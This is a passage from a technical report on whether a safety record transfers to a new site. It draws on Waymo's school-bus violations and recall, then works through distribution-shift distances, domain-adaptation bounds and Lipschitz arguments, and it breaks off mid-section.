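A system can have a low crash rate at a new site while repeatedly breaking a safety rule there. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation in October and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

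Most of the documented cases came from Austin, where the school district recorded 19 in the first months of the school year. In one, the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. On 20 November the district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo refused, a district spokesperson told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

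Waymo said it had updated the software by 17 November, and it filed a recall on 10 December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would set off again before the bus had switched off its red lights or folded back its stop arm. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. None had to go to a garage, because Waymo owns the cars and had already sent them the new software.

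The violations continued, and the district counted its 20th on 1 December. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports a total of 23 by late January, plus nine in Atlanta since May 2025. Sources disagree about how many of the Austin cases came after the update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports five in November alone, while CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least four by January.

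The best-documented event happened on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On a clear, dry morning, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars with human drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a prompt to a remote assistant, a person who can advise the car from a distance, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth human driver passed. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car then passed the bus, and the car behind it followed.

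In this case, the software initially did the right thing, but a person more than a thousand miles away gave it the wrong answer. The remote staff are part of the system that moves to a new city, and a safety record for the software alone would have left out this failure.

Investigators have not determined why the other violations happened. One possible explanation is local shift, meaning that Austin's buses or streets differ from the ones Waymo used to develop and test its response to school buses. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo met the district in December to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions", which suggests that the appearance of the signals may have mattered. The legal duty was the same elsewhere, since all 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing lights and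 an extended stop arm.

A general software fault is at least as plausible. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall covers releases from 20 August 2025 up to the 5 November release, and applied to the whole affected fleet rather than to one city. The recall report also describes features meant to keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles, and a car with such a feature might set off again to get out of a bus's way. The similar cases in Atlanta also fit this explanation, but Atlanta's count starts in May. If any of its nine cases came before 20 August, a fault introduced in the release of that date can't explain all of them.

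Austin may also have been better at detecting violations. Its school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm, and a city without such cameras could have the same violation rate and report none. Waymo said in January that its cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week nationally and that they did better than human drivers, who commit more than 10,000 violations a year around the district's buses. Nobody outside the company can calculate violation rates or check that comparison without the number of encounters in Austin for both Waymo's cars and human drivers.

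The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles on 9 November 2026 because most of the incidents it knew of had occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete. If only four or five of the cases the district had counted by January came after the update, NHTSA must be including later cases, cases from elsewhere, or both. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, though schools were closed for part of that time.

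None of the Austin incidents involved a collision, so the injury rates in the table don't include them. The same is true of the December 2025 incident in San Francisco, when a major power failure put out the traffic lights and Waymo's cars stopped and blocked other traffic. Anyone applying a safety record to a new city has to decide in advance which failures to count.

Other failures depend on conditions that can occur in any city but are more common in some. According to a 2026 NHTSA recall notice, Waymo's software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim measure. NHTSA describes another recall in which cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed, and Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix. In both cases, Waymo narrowed the operational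 design domain before it had repaired the controller. Such a restriction protects people only if the company can recognise the dangerous condition in time, and weather limits would reduce service more in a city with frequent floods.

### Moving a learned planner to another city

Waymo maps and tests in a new city before it carries passengers there, so its experience doesn't show what happens when a controller moves without preparation. Researchers can test such a move safely in simulation. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path, to imitate human drivers in Boston. The planner succeeded in 42% of simulated scenarios from Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left.

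Success here means the car came close enough to its goal before time ran out. The other 58% can include cars that were slow or stuck, as well as cars that crashed or left the road, so the figure is not a collision rate.

Wang and colleagues then adapted the planner with a method they call NOMAD, which uses no recordings of Singapore drivers. They built a simulator from the city's lane map, speed limits and typical traffic density, and placed cars in it at feasible starting points with goals to reach. Every car ran a copy of the same planner. A car earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. The planner learned by trial and error to raise the following quantity:

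J = (reward objective) − λ · D(π⁰ ‖ π)

π⁰ is the original Boston planner and π is the adapted one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations the cars meet. It grows when the adapted planner gives little probability to actions that were likely under the Boston planner, so this term penalizes departures from human-like driving that only gain points. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. The planner would keep Boston driving patterns that don't work in Singapore if λ were too high, and it might drive in ways no human would expect if λ were too low.

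After adaptation, the success rate rose to over 90%. A score for how closely the simulated driving resembled real Singapore driving rose from 0.679 to about 0.765. Much of the original loss therefore seems to have come from road layout and which side of the road cars drive on, both of which a developer can learn from a map before sending any cars. Local drivers' habits are harder to learn this way, since the other cars in the training simulator were copies of the planner.

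*RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) deals with planners that go directly from camera images to a path. It stores a library of typical human paths, each paired with a learned code for the kind of scene in which it occurs. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from similar past examples, compares a new scene with the stored codes and predicts a path. It also gives a variance, which is large when little in the library resembles the scene. Developers can use this variance to choose recordings from the new city for further training.

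Yasarla and colleagues report that adaptation with RoCA clearly outperformed ordinary retraining on data from the target city. Wang and colleagues cite the same work as showing that, without adaptation, driving systems in a new city collide substantially more often and plan paths substantially farther from the human driver's. They also cite results from Wayve, a British self-driving company, showing that its large models transferred without local data to cities similar to those in training but needed local demonstrations where traffic patterns were distinctly different.

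These experiments are weaker evidence than driving on the road. Tests on recorded drives are the weakest, because the recording follows the human driver's path whatever the planner proposes. If the planner drifts towards the kerb, the next image still comes from the middle of the lane, so its errors never accumulate. Closed-loop simulation corrects this, but its vehicles, pedestrians and sensors are only as realistic as their models. Wang and colleagues also set aside only two hours of driving per city for testing, in 800 scenarios of nine seconds each. That is enough to distinguish 42% from 90%, but too little to reveal anything about failures as rare as Waymo's injury crashes, which occur about once in 1.5 million miles.

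### Robots in unfamiliar rooms

Robots that handle objects face a similar problem indoors, where a different lamp or table can make a learned policy fail. Training in many places helps. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, found that the number of different environments and objects in the training data mattered far more than the number of demonstrations. With enough variety, their policies for two tasks succeeded about 90% of the time in new environments with new objects. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, tested its model π0.5 (2025) on chores in homes that were not in its training data. After training in about 100 environments, the model performed nearly as well as a version trained in the test environments.

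A 90% success rate means one failure in ten attempts. That may be acceptable when a failure means dropping a sponge, but not when the robot is handling a knife near a person. These tests mostly measure whether the robot finished the task rather than whether it caused harm.

Testing a robot under every lighting condition is slow, so Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) propose a faster check in *Predictive Red Teaming*. They use a generative image editor to change the lighting, background or objects in images that the robot recorded under normal conditions. A detector fitted to the robot's policy then estimates how unusual each edited image is for that policy, and they use these estimates to predict its success rate under each change. Across more than 500 trials on real robots in twelve altered conditions, the predicted and actual success rates differed by less than 0.19 on average.

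With an error of that size, a policy with a predicted success rate of 70% might succeed about half the time, or nearly nine times in ten. The forecast is therefore too rough to use for certifying a robot at a new site, but it can show which changes to worry about first. When the researchers collected extra training data under the conditions with the worst forecasts, success rates under those conditions rose to two to seven times their earlier level. Because the method relies on edited images, it covers only changes visible to a camera, such as a darker kitchen, and not a drawer that sticks or a floor on which the wheels slip.

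## How is the difference between two sites measured?

An assessor can often calculate how different two sites are before the controller operates at the target. The invented weather example illustrates the usual measures. The source has 10% rain and the target has 40%. The shares of condition c at the source and the target are p(c) and q(c).

### Comparing the mix of conditions

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sites give to the same event. For a list of conditions, it equals half the sum of the differences in their shares:

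TV = ½ Σ |q(c) − p(c)| = ½ (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30

Total variation runs from 0 to 1. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, warn that some authors define it as twice the value used here, so a published 0.60 may mean the same as 0.30 in this report. Total variation detects any difference in the recorded mix of conditions, but it treats all conditions as equally different from each other, so replacing drizzle with heavier drizzle counts as much as replacing it with a blizzard.

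Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how easily data from the target could be told apart from data from the source:

KL = Σ q(c) ln(q(c)/p(c)) = 0.4 ln 4 + 0.6 ln(2/3) = 0.31 nats

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten independent scenarios from the target would typically favour the target mix over the source mix by about 22 to 1, since e^3.1 is about 22. The divergence depends on direction, and that of the source from the target is only 0.23 nats.

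Chi-square divergence gives most weight to conditions that are common at the target and rare at the source, where the source record is thinnest:

χ² = Σ (q(c) − p(c))² / p(c) = 0.09/0.1 + 0.09/0.9 = 1.0

Weather statistics and traffic counts are enough to estimate all three when the list of conditions is short. Camera images and other detailed measurements are much harder to compare. Two samples hardly ever contain the same image, so a naive comparison would give a total variation of 1 even between two days in the same city. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, show that the simple estimate of total variation may not converge to the true value, however much data one collects. They also note that a standard estimate of Kullback–Leibler divergence does converge, but can do so arbitrarily slowly.

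### Measures that use similarity

Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, so calculating it requires a distance between conditions. For example, the probability of rain might differ by 0.30 between two cities. If clear weather is 0 and rain is 1, then 0.30 of the probability has to move a distance of 1, and the Wasserstein distance is 0.30. If the scale is rainfall and rain means 5 mm per hour, the Wasserstein distance is 1.5 mm per hour.

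The Wasserstein distance is useful when the data from two sites don't overlap. Suppose a robot always stops in 2.0 metres at one site and 2.1 metres at another. The Wasserstein distance between the sites is 0.1 metres, and it would be 18 metres if the second stopping distance were 20 metres. In both cases, total variation is 1 and Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prefer the Wasserstein distance for this reason when comparing a learned model of a system's behaviour with the real system.

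Wasserstein distance can also miss differences that matter. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) compares a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 with a rippled one, whose density is 1 + sin(2πnx). As n grows, the ripples get finer and the Wasserstein distance shrinks towards zero, because probability only has to move from each crest to the next trough. Total variation stays at about 0.32. If two sites had these distributions and a controller failed only on the crests, its failure rate would differ substantially between them, even when the Wasserstein distance was close to zero.

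Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a similarity score k, known as a kernel, and checks whether scenarios are more similar within sites than between them:

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

Here E is an average, x and x′ are independent scenarios from the source, and y and y′ are from the target. With a score of 1 for the same weather and 0 otherwise, the MMD is 0.42. Anyone with samples from both sites can calculate it, and its error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. But the differences it detects depend on k. If k rates all night scenes as nearly identical, a change in street lighting will barely affect the MMD.

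*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) measures the difference by pooling scenes from both sites and training a classifier to guess which site each came from. If the best classifier of a chosen type misclassifies a share e₁ of the source scenes and e₂ of the target scenes, the discrepancy is 2(1 − e₁ − e₂). In the weather example, the best rule is to guess "target" whenever it rains, which is wrong for 10% of source scenes and 60% of target scenes. The discrepancy is therefore 0.6, and the paper's bound on risk uses half of it, 0.30.

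This method needs only scenes, not a record of outcomes. Finding the best classifier is usually too hard to compute, so people use the best one they can train, which makes the measured discrepancy too small if a better classifier exists. The discrepancy also depends on which classifiers are allowed. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that it is always zero if the only classifiers allowed are "always source" and "always target", and equals total variation (up to a factor of two) if every classifier is allowed.

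The table adds a target site with 40% rain and 1% snow, but the source site had no snow. The Wasserstein distance is calculated with clear at 0, rain at 1 and snow at 2.

| Measure | 40% rain | 40% rain, 1% snow |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Kullback–Leibler, target from source | 0.31 | infinite |
| Chi-square, target from source | 1.0 | infinite |
| Wasserstein | 0.30 | 0.32 |
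| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Half the classifier discrepancy | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The Kullback–Leibler and chi-square divergences become infinite because both divide by the source share, which is zero for snow. The other measures hardly change. But if the controller failed in every snowy scenario, its failure rate would rise by 0.01, ten times the limit of 0.001 used earlier.

### From a distance to a limit on risk

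Suppose the move is a pure covariate shift, so the failure rate r(c) within each condition stays the same. The change in the overall rate is then

R_target − R_source = Σ (q(c) − p(c)) · r(c)

Because each r(c) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when the controller always fails in the conditions that become more common and never fails in the others. The sum then equals the total variation, so the failure rate can change by at most 0.30. The true change in the example is 0.00027, over a thousand times smaller. The bound is so loose because it ignores the source record. The source failure rate was 0.00019, but it would have been at least 0.1 if the controller had failed in every rainy scenario.

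The chi-square bound does use the source record. Because the differences q(c) − p(c) add up to zero, one can subtract R_source from every r(c) without changing the sum. Dividing one factor by √p(c) and multiplying the other by it gives

R_target − R_source = Σ [(q(c) − p(c)) / √p(c)] · [√p(c) · (r(c) − R_source)]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits such a sum to √χ² · √V, where V is the variance of the failure rate across source conditions. V is unknown, but for rates between 0 and 1 it can't exceed R_source(1 − R_source). Therefore

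|R_target − R_source| ≤ √(χ² · R_source · (1 − R_source)) = √(1.0 × 0.00019 × 0.99981) ≈ 0.014

That bound is about twenty times tighter than the total-variation bound, but it still allows an increase of 73 times the source rate. The worst case it covers is a controller that always fails in a small group of source scenarios. With the true V, the bound would be exactly 0.00027, but calculating V requires the failure rate in rain, and the source record may contain no rainy failures.

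Because of the square root, the bound gets looser relative to the failure rate as failures get rarer. A controller that fails a hundred times less often gets a bound only ten times smaller. If each mile is treated as a scenario, Waymo's rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million scenarios, and with a chi-square of 1.0 the bound would allow an increase of about 820 crashes per million miles.

A bound based on ratios works much better here. The target rate can't exceed the source rate multiplied by the largest value of q(c)/p(c), which is 4 for rain, so it is at most 0.00076. That is below the limit of 0.001. Gibbs and Su list an equivalent measure, the separation distance, which is the largest value of 1 − p(c)/q(c) and equals 0.75 here. Unlike the other two bounds, the ratio bound shrinks in proportion to the source rate, but it becomes infinite if the target has any condition that the source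 lacked, however rare.

The ratio bound also fails under concept shift. The invented target city with poor drainage has the same 40% rain and therefore the same distances, but its failure rate is 0.00206, nearly three times the bound.

### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David and colleagues allow for concept shift with an extra term. Their bound applies to a classifier h, such as a pedestrian detector, chosen from some class of models:

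ε_target(h) ≤ ε_source(h) + ½ d + λ

Here ε is the error rate and d is the classifier discrepancy, calculated for the sets of cases on which two models in the class disagree. λ is the error of the best joint model, meaning the smallest sum of source and target error that any single model in the class achieves.

The proof compares h with that joint model. At the target, h can be wrong only where the joint model is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement at the target exceeds the rate at the source by at most ½ d. At the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

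The first two terms are measurable, at a price. With m scenes from each site, the bound needs an extra allowance for sampling error:

4 √((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

v is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the class of models is, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. For a very simple class with v = 10, 100,000 scenes from each site and 95% confidence, the allowance is 0.20. Getting it below 0.001 would take more than seven billion scenes from each site.

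An assessor can't estimate λ from unlabelled data alone, because λ includes an error rate at the target, and measuring an error rate requires the right answers. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating this term usually requires some labelled target data. To get those labels, a hospital would have to wait to see which patients have sepsis. Once an assessor has enough labelled cases to estimate λ, they can measure the fixed model's target error directly and don't need the bound.

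It seems reasonable to argue that λ is at most a few percent, because if a competent radiologist reads X-rays well at both hospitals, a sufficiently flexible model presumably could too. The same reasoning is much harder to defend when the safety claim concerns one failure in ten thousand and λ has to be correspondingly small.

### Why unlabelled data can't settle the matter

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no method can avoid λ without further assumptions. In a driving version of one of its examples, the only road-friction readings at the source are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on, and the controller never fails. The only readings at the target are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on, and the controller always fails. No reading occurs at both sites, so the risk at a given reading never changes between them, and the move counts as covariate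 shift. If the allowed models predict failure below some friction threshold, the discrepancy is tiny because the readings are interleaved. But a model trained at the source predicts "no failure" everywhere and is wrong almost everywhere at the target.

The general proof uses two target sites with identical unlabelled data and opposite outcomes. A learning method receives the same information in both cases, so it must give the same answer, and its two error rates add to 1. For any method, there is therefore a target where its error is at least one half with probability at least one half. This holds when covariate shift and a small discrepancy are guaranteed but λ may be large. A similar theorem covers covariate shift and a small λ with a large discrepancy. The argument also applies to an assessor predicting a fixed controller's failure rate from the same data.

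These are worst cases, and real friction readings don't alternate between safe and deadly. But ruling out such jumps requires an assumption about how smoothly risk varies, and unlabelled target data can't confirm that assumption. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that even under very strong assumptions, the total sample required can grow without limit as the number of possible situations grows. In some settings, most of that sample can be unlabelled target data, which is cheaper to collect than labelled data.

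### The choice of features, scale and sample

Every distance depends on what people record. Recording more detail can turn some concept shift into covariate shift, as described earlier, but it also makes the distance larger. Suppose an assessor records ten independent conditions, each of which rises from 10% to 40% between the two sites, as rain does. Their Kullback–Leibler divergences add up to 3.1. For chi-square, the values of 1 + χ² multiply, so χ² becomes 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023, and the bound on the change in risk grows from 0.014 for one condition to 0.44 for all ten.

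Measuring distance on features that a neural network has learned avoids long lists of conditions, but the network may have discarded information that matters. In the extreme case, Zhao and colleagues note, a network turns every input into the same constant, so every distance is zero. They also construct a less obvious example in which one simple rule initially classifies every case at both sites correctly. After a transformation makes the two sites' features match exactly, any model that classifies a case correctly at one site misclassifies the matching case at the other.

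Differences in prevalence cause a similar problem. In the chest X-ray study described earlier, the share of images showing pneumonia differed by about 33 percentage points between two hospital systems. If a network's features had the same distribution at both, it would flag the same share of images at each, and its error rates at the two systems would add up to at least that difference. A developer who reduces the measured distance by making the feature distributions match can therefore make the model less safe.

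Estimating Wasserstein distance also takes very large samples when scenarios have many features. Suppose scenarios have ten features, each spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the distance between two scenarios is their largest difference in any feature. A box with sides of 0.37 around a recorded scenario covers 0.37¹⁰ of the space, or about one part in 20,000. The boxes around 10,000 recorded scenarios cover at most half the space, so a new scenario from the same distribution has at least a 50% chance of being more than 0.18 from every recorded one. The Wasserstein distance between the sample and the distribution it came from is therefore at least 0.09. A million scenarios lower this minimum only to about 0.06, and halving it takes 1,024 times as much data.

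Sriperumbudur and colleagues describe estimates of Wasserstein distance as simple to implement whatever the number of features, but the accuracy of those estimates does depend on the number of features. Even two samples from the same city would appear at least 0.09 apart on average. An assessor can check for this error by splitting the source record in half at random and measuring the distance between the halves before comparing the two sites.

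### Comparing a test suite with real conditions

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) use total variation to judge whether a set of test scenarios matches the conditions a vehicle will meet. They also use Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint and so stays finite when a condition is missing from one of them. They estimate the share of each of their 32 categories on the road by updating a prior estimate with observed counts. They express their confidence in the prior as a number of imaginary observations, between 5 and 20, and report the resulting range of distances.

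The paper's example uses a synthetic suite of 1,600 scenarios that deliberately adds bad weather, night driving and heavy traffic. The total variation between the suite and the road is reported as 0.0011 to 0.0045, which the paper interprets as a close match. That range seems too small, because applying the stated extra weights to the baseline mix moves about 0.11 of the probability, roughly 25 times the upper figure. The reported distance also rises almost exactly in proportion to the weight of the prior, as it would if the observed road counts had the same proportions as the suite. The example shows how to carry uncertainty through the calculation, but it probably doesn't show that a suite with so many extra hard cases represents the road.

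Even a true distance of 0.0045 would matter for rare failures, because the total-variation bound would allow the failure rates at the two sites to differ by up to 0.0045, more than four times the limit of 0.001 in their later paper.

In that 2026 paper, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose using the measure to support the assessor's confidence that a new site is no worse than the old one. Total variation can't do this alone, because it measures the size of a change but not whether the change is for the better. A fall in adverse scenarios from 14% to 9% and a rise from 9% to 14% both give 0.05. The assessor also has to know which conditions became more common and whether the controller handles them badly.

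### Does a larger distance mean a larger drop?

The change in a failure rate between two sites splits exactly into two parts:

R_target − R_source = Σ (q(c) − p(c)) · r_source(c) + Σ q(c) · (r_target(c) − r_source(c))

The first sum is the part of the increase due to the mix of conditions, and the second is the part due to concept shift. For the city with poor drainage, they are 0.00027 and 0.0016, so concept shift causes about 86% of the increase. The distances in the table are unrelated to concept shift, so they can predict a drop in performance only where the mix causes most of it.

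The robot experiments by Majumdar and colleagues are the most favourable evidence so far, because their forecasts from edited images were roughly right. But every change was visible in the images, and the researchers fitted their measure to one policy, so it probably ignored many differences that don't affect the robot. A general distance between sites has neither advantage. In the chest X-ray study, for instance, the network could tell the two hospital systems apart almost perfectly. That puts the classifier discrepancy between them close to its maximum of 2 and makes the Ben-David bound useless, whether or not the differences the network detected affect diagnosis.

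Evidence from hospitals is less encouraging. The reweighting test in Ren and colleagues' study of psychiatric readmissions comes closest to separating concept shift from a difference in patient mix at real sites, and its result fits concept shift better. A model can also transfer better in one direction than the other, as with the heart-failure models that Sumsion and colleagues moved between two hospitals. Total variation, Wasserstein distance and MMD are the same in both directions, so they can't predict which move will go better. Kullback–Leibler and chi-square divergences depend on direction, but they describe only how the patients differ.

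## When does smooth behaviour limit the change in risk?

As the example with interleaved friction readings showed, a distance between two sites limits the change in risk only if similar scenarios carry similar risk. Real braking is usually smoother, because a little less grip makes a car stop a little later. The Lipschitz constant L of a cost c measures this smoothness. It is the largest factor by which c can magnify a difference between two scenarios x and y:

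|c(y) − c(x)| ≤ L · |y − x|

### The bound on average cost

Suppose an assessor pairs source scenarios with target scenarios, so that the pairs contain every scenario as often as it occurs at its own site. Mathematicians call such a pairing a coupling. The difference between the two average costs is then the average difference within the pairs:

E_target[c] − E_source[c] = E[c(y) − c(x)] ≤ L · E|y − x|

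This holds for any coupling, including the one with the smallest average distance between partners. That smallest average is the Wasserstein distance W, so

|E_target[c] − E_source[c]| ≤ L · W

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) derives this bound from the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem. The theorem also implies that no tighter bound is possible if L is all we know about the cost, because some cost with that constant comes arbitrarily close to the bound.

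The derivation uses the same cost function at both sites, so it covers only changes in the mix of scenarios. If cars in one city need more road to stop at the same recorded friction, that is concept shift, which the bound does not cover.

For example, a car that brakes fully from 15 m/s (54 km/h) stops in v²/(2gμ) = 11.47/μ metres, where v is the initial speed, g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the friction between tyres and road. As friction falls, this distance grows at a rate of 11.47/μ² metres per unit of friction, which is highest where friction is lowest. If friction never falls below 0.5, L is 45.9 metres per unit.

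Now suppose friction is always 0.8 at the source and 0.7 at the target. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1, and the bound allows the average stopping distance to change by up to 4.6 metres. The average actually grows by 2.05 metres, from 14.3 to 16.4.

The bound is too high by a factor of about two because it uses the slope at a friction of 0.5, which neither site has. If the assessor knew that friction always stayed between 0.7 and 0.8, L would be 23.4 and the bound 2.3 metres. If they had to allow for friction as low as 0.1, roughly that of ice, L would be 1,147 and the bound 115 metres. L therefore depends on the worst conditions the assessor can't rule out, which are usually the conditions with the least data.

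The bound also depends on the scale the assessor uses. Stopping distance is proportional to 1/μ, so if the assessor records 1/μ instead of μ, L is 11.47 everywhere, W is 0.179, and the bound is exactly 2.05 metres. More generally, the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the measure of how far probability moves should reflect which situations are similar for the task. A navigation task, for example, might use the length of the shortest route between two places. The physics of braking gives a good scale, but nobody has a comparable formula for camera images.

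### From average cost to failures

A limit on the average stopping distance does not limit the crash rate. Suppose an obstacle always appears 16 metres ahead, and the car stops in 15.9 metres at a friction of 0.72 but needs 16.2 metres at 0.71. If friction is always 0.72 at the source site and 0.71 at the target site, it differs by only 0.01, yet the crash rate rises from 0 to 1.

The failure indicator, which is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, jumps at a friction of about 0.717. Two friction values on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close, so no finite L works.

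The usual repair replaces the jump with a ramp. Let m be the safety margin, the distance left in front of the car when it stops, which is negative if the car needed more road than it had. For a chosen width b, define

h = 1 if m ≤ 0, h = 1 − m/b if 0 < m < b, h = 0 if m ≥ b

The ramp h is never below the failure indicator, so its average at the target is at least the target failure rate. If the sites differ only in friction, the Lipschitz constant of h is at most L/b. And h is zero for every run with at least b metres to spare. Applying the bound to h gives

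target failure rate ≤ source rate of runs with a margin below b + L · W / b

With a width of 10 metres, the added term is 4.59/10, or 0.46. Even if every source run had stopped with more than 10 metres to spare, the bound would allow crashes in 46% of target scenarios. To reduce the added term to 0.001, the friction at the two sites would have to differ by no more than about 0.0002, or the cars would have to stop with 4.6 kilometres to spare.

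The bound is this weak because W is an average, and the bound has to hold however the loss is spread across runs. An average loss of 4.6 metres could mean that every run loses 4.6 metres, or that 46% of runs lose 10 metres and the others lose nothing.

An exact calculation helps only a little. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) shows that, apart from special cases, the highest failure probability at any site within a given distance equals the probability, at the source site, of an enlarged set of failures that includes near misses. At the worst target site, near misses become failures, starting with the runs that came closest to failing, until the distance limit is reached.

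Suppose the source margins are spread evenly between 10 and 50 metres, and the distribution of margins can shift by up to 4.59 metres on average. At the worst possible target site, every run with a source margin below 21.6 metres then becomes a crash, which is 29% of runs. This is lower than 46% but still far above 0.001. Using the ramp's exact source average with the best possible width gives the same figure, so no argument from the same information could give a lower bound.

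### Matching every scenario

The answer improves greatly if no scenario changes much. Suppose the assessor can pair the scenarios so that friction differs by at most 0.1 in every pair, rather than on average. No target run then has a margin more than 4.6 metres below its partner's. If a target run fails, its partner at the source must have stopped with less than 4.6 metres to spare or failed itself, so

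target failure rate ≤ source rate of runs with less than 4.6 metres to spare

This bound has no added term, so it can be useful for rare failures. If none of 10,000 source runs has less than 4.6 metres to spare, the 95% upper limit on the rate of runs with margins that small is 0.0003, below the limit of 0.001 used earlier. For the site with margins between 10 and 50 metres, the bound falls from 29% to zero.

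The matching is hard to verify. The pairing can use each source scenario only as often as it occurs, so a target scenario can resemble a source scenario and still go unpaired. If it rains in 10% of source scenarios and 40% of target scenarios, three-quarters of the rainy target scenarios can't be paired with a rainy source scenario, even though each resembles one.

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) allow for unmatched scenarios in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*. In their model, designed for prediction intervals, a share ρ of cases may move anywhere and the rest move by at most ε. Applying the model to failures adds ρ to the bound, because every unmatched scenario might be a crash. In the rain example, ρ is 0.30. To stay within a limit of 0.001, the assessor would need to match at least 999 of every 1,000 target scenarios.

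The problem is worse when the assessor has only samples. In the earlier ten-feature example, an assessor couldn't match a city even to its own record within 0.1. They could match on friction alone, but only if they knew the other nine features had no effect on the margin.

A sample can also miss the scenarios that matter most. If one target scenario in 5,000 involves a patch of ice, there is an 82% chance that 1,000 recorded scenarios contain none. And a car can't easily measure friction on a road where it hasn't braked hard.

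### How differences grow in a closed loop

The braking example treats a stop as one event, but in a closed loop, a controller that acts ten times a second makes 100 linked decisions in ten seconds. Let e_t be the difference between runs at the two sites after t steps. Each step magnifies the existing difference by at most K, the Lipschitz constant of one step of the closed loop. The difference between the sites then adds a new disturbance of at most d:

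e_{t+1} ≤ K · e_t + d

If the runs start from the same state, repeating this for n steps gives

e_n ≤ d · (1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1))

Asadi and colleagues prove the same bound for the Wasserstein distance between the states that a learned model predicts and the states of the real system. The bound is tight for deterministic linear systems. They also show that K can be the smaller of the two systems' constants, so an assessor who knows K for a simulator doesn't have to know it for the real road. The assessor still needs d, which must cover every state the car could reach.

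The table gives the largest possible difference as a multiple of d.

| Steps | K = 0.95 | K = 1 | K = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 18.5 | 50 | 209 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 100 | 2,610 |
| 200 | 20.0 | 200 | 345,832 |

After 100 steps, a disturbance of 1 cm per step could put the car 26 metres off course if the factor K is 1.05, but only 20 cm if K is 0.95. When K is below 1, the car's total deviation never exceeds d/(1 − K), where d is the disturbance per step, however long the run. *Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System* (2026) gives the same two cases for a learned model of an underground reservoir.

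Other people on the road add a second feedback loop. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) considers a vehicle whose path affects how the people around it move. A change in the vehicle's policy alters its own path and then theirs, so the two sums multiply. If both factors are 1.05 and the other constants are 1, a change in the control input could grow by a factor of 6.8 million over 100 steps. If both factors are 0.95, it could grow by a factor of about 415.

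Giving future costs less weight is one way to keep the bound finite when differences grow. In *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026), the long-run cost has a finite Lipschitz constant if the discount rate exceeds the growth rate of the dynamics. Discounting makes sense for money but much less for crashes, because cancelling a growth factor of 1.05 per step would mean counting a crash 100 steps ahead as less than 1% of a crash now.

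### Contraction depends on the whole loop

A closed loop with K below 1 is a contraction, which means that two runs starting from different states move closer together at every step. Consider a lane-keeping controller that removes 5% of the car's distance x from the centre of the lane at each step:

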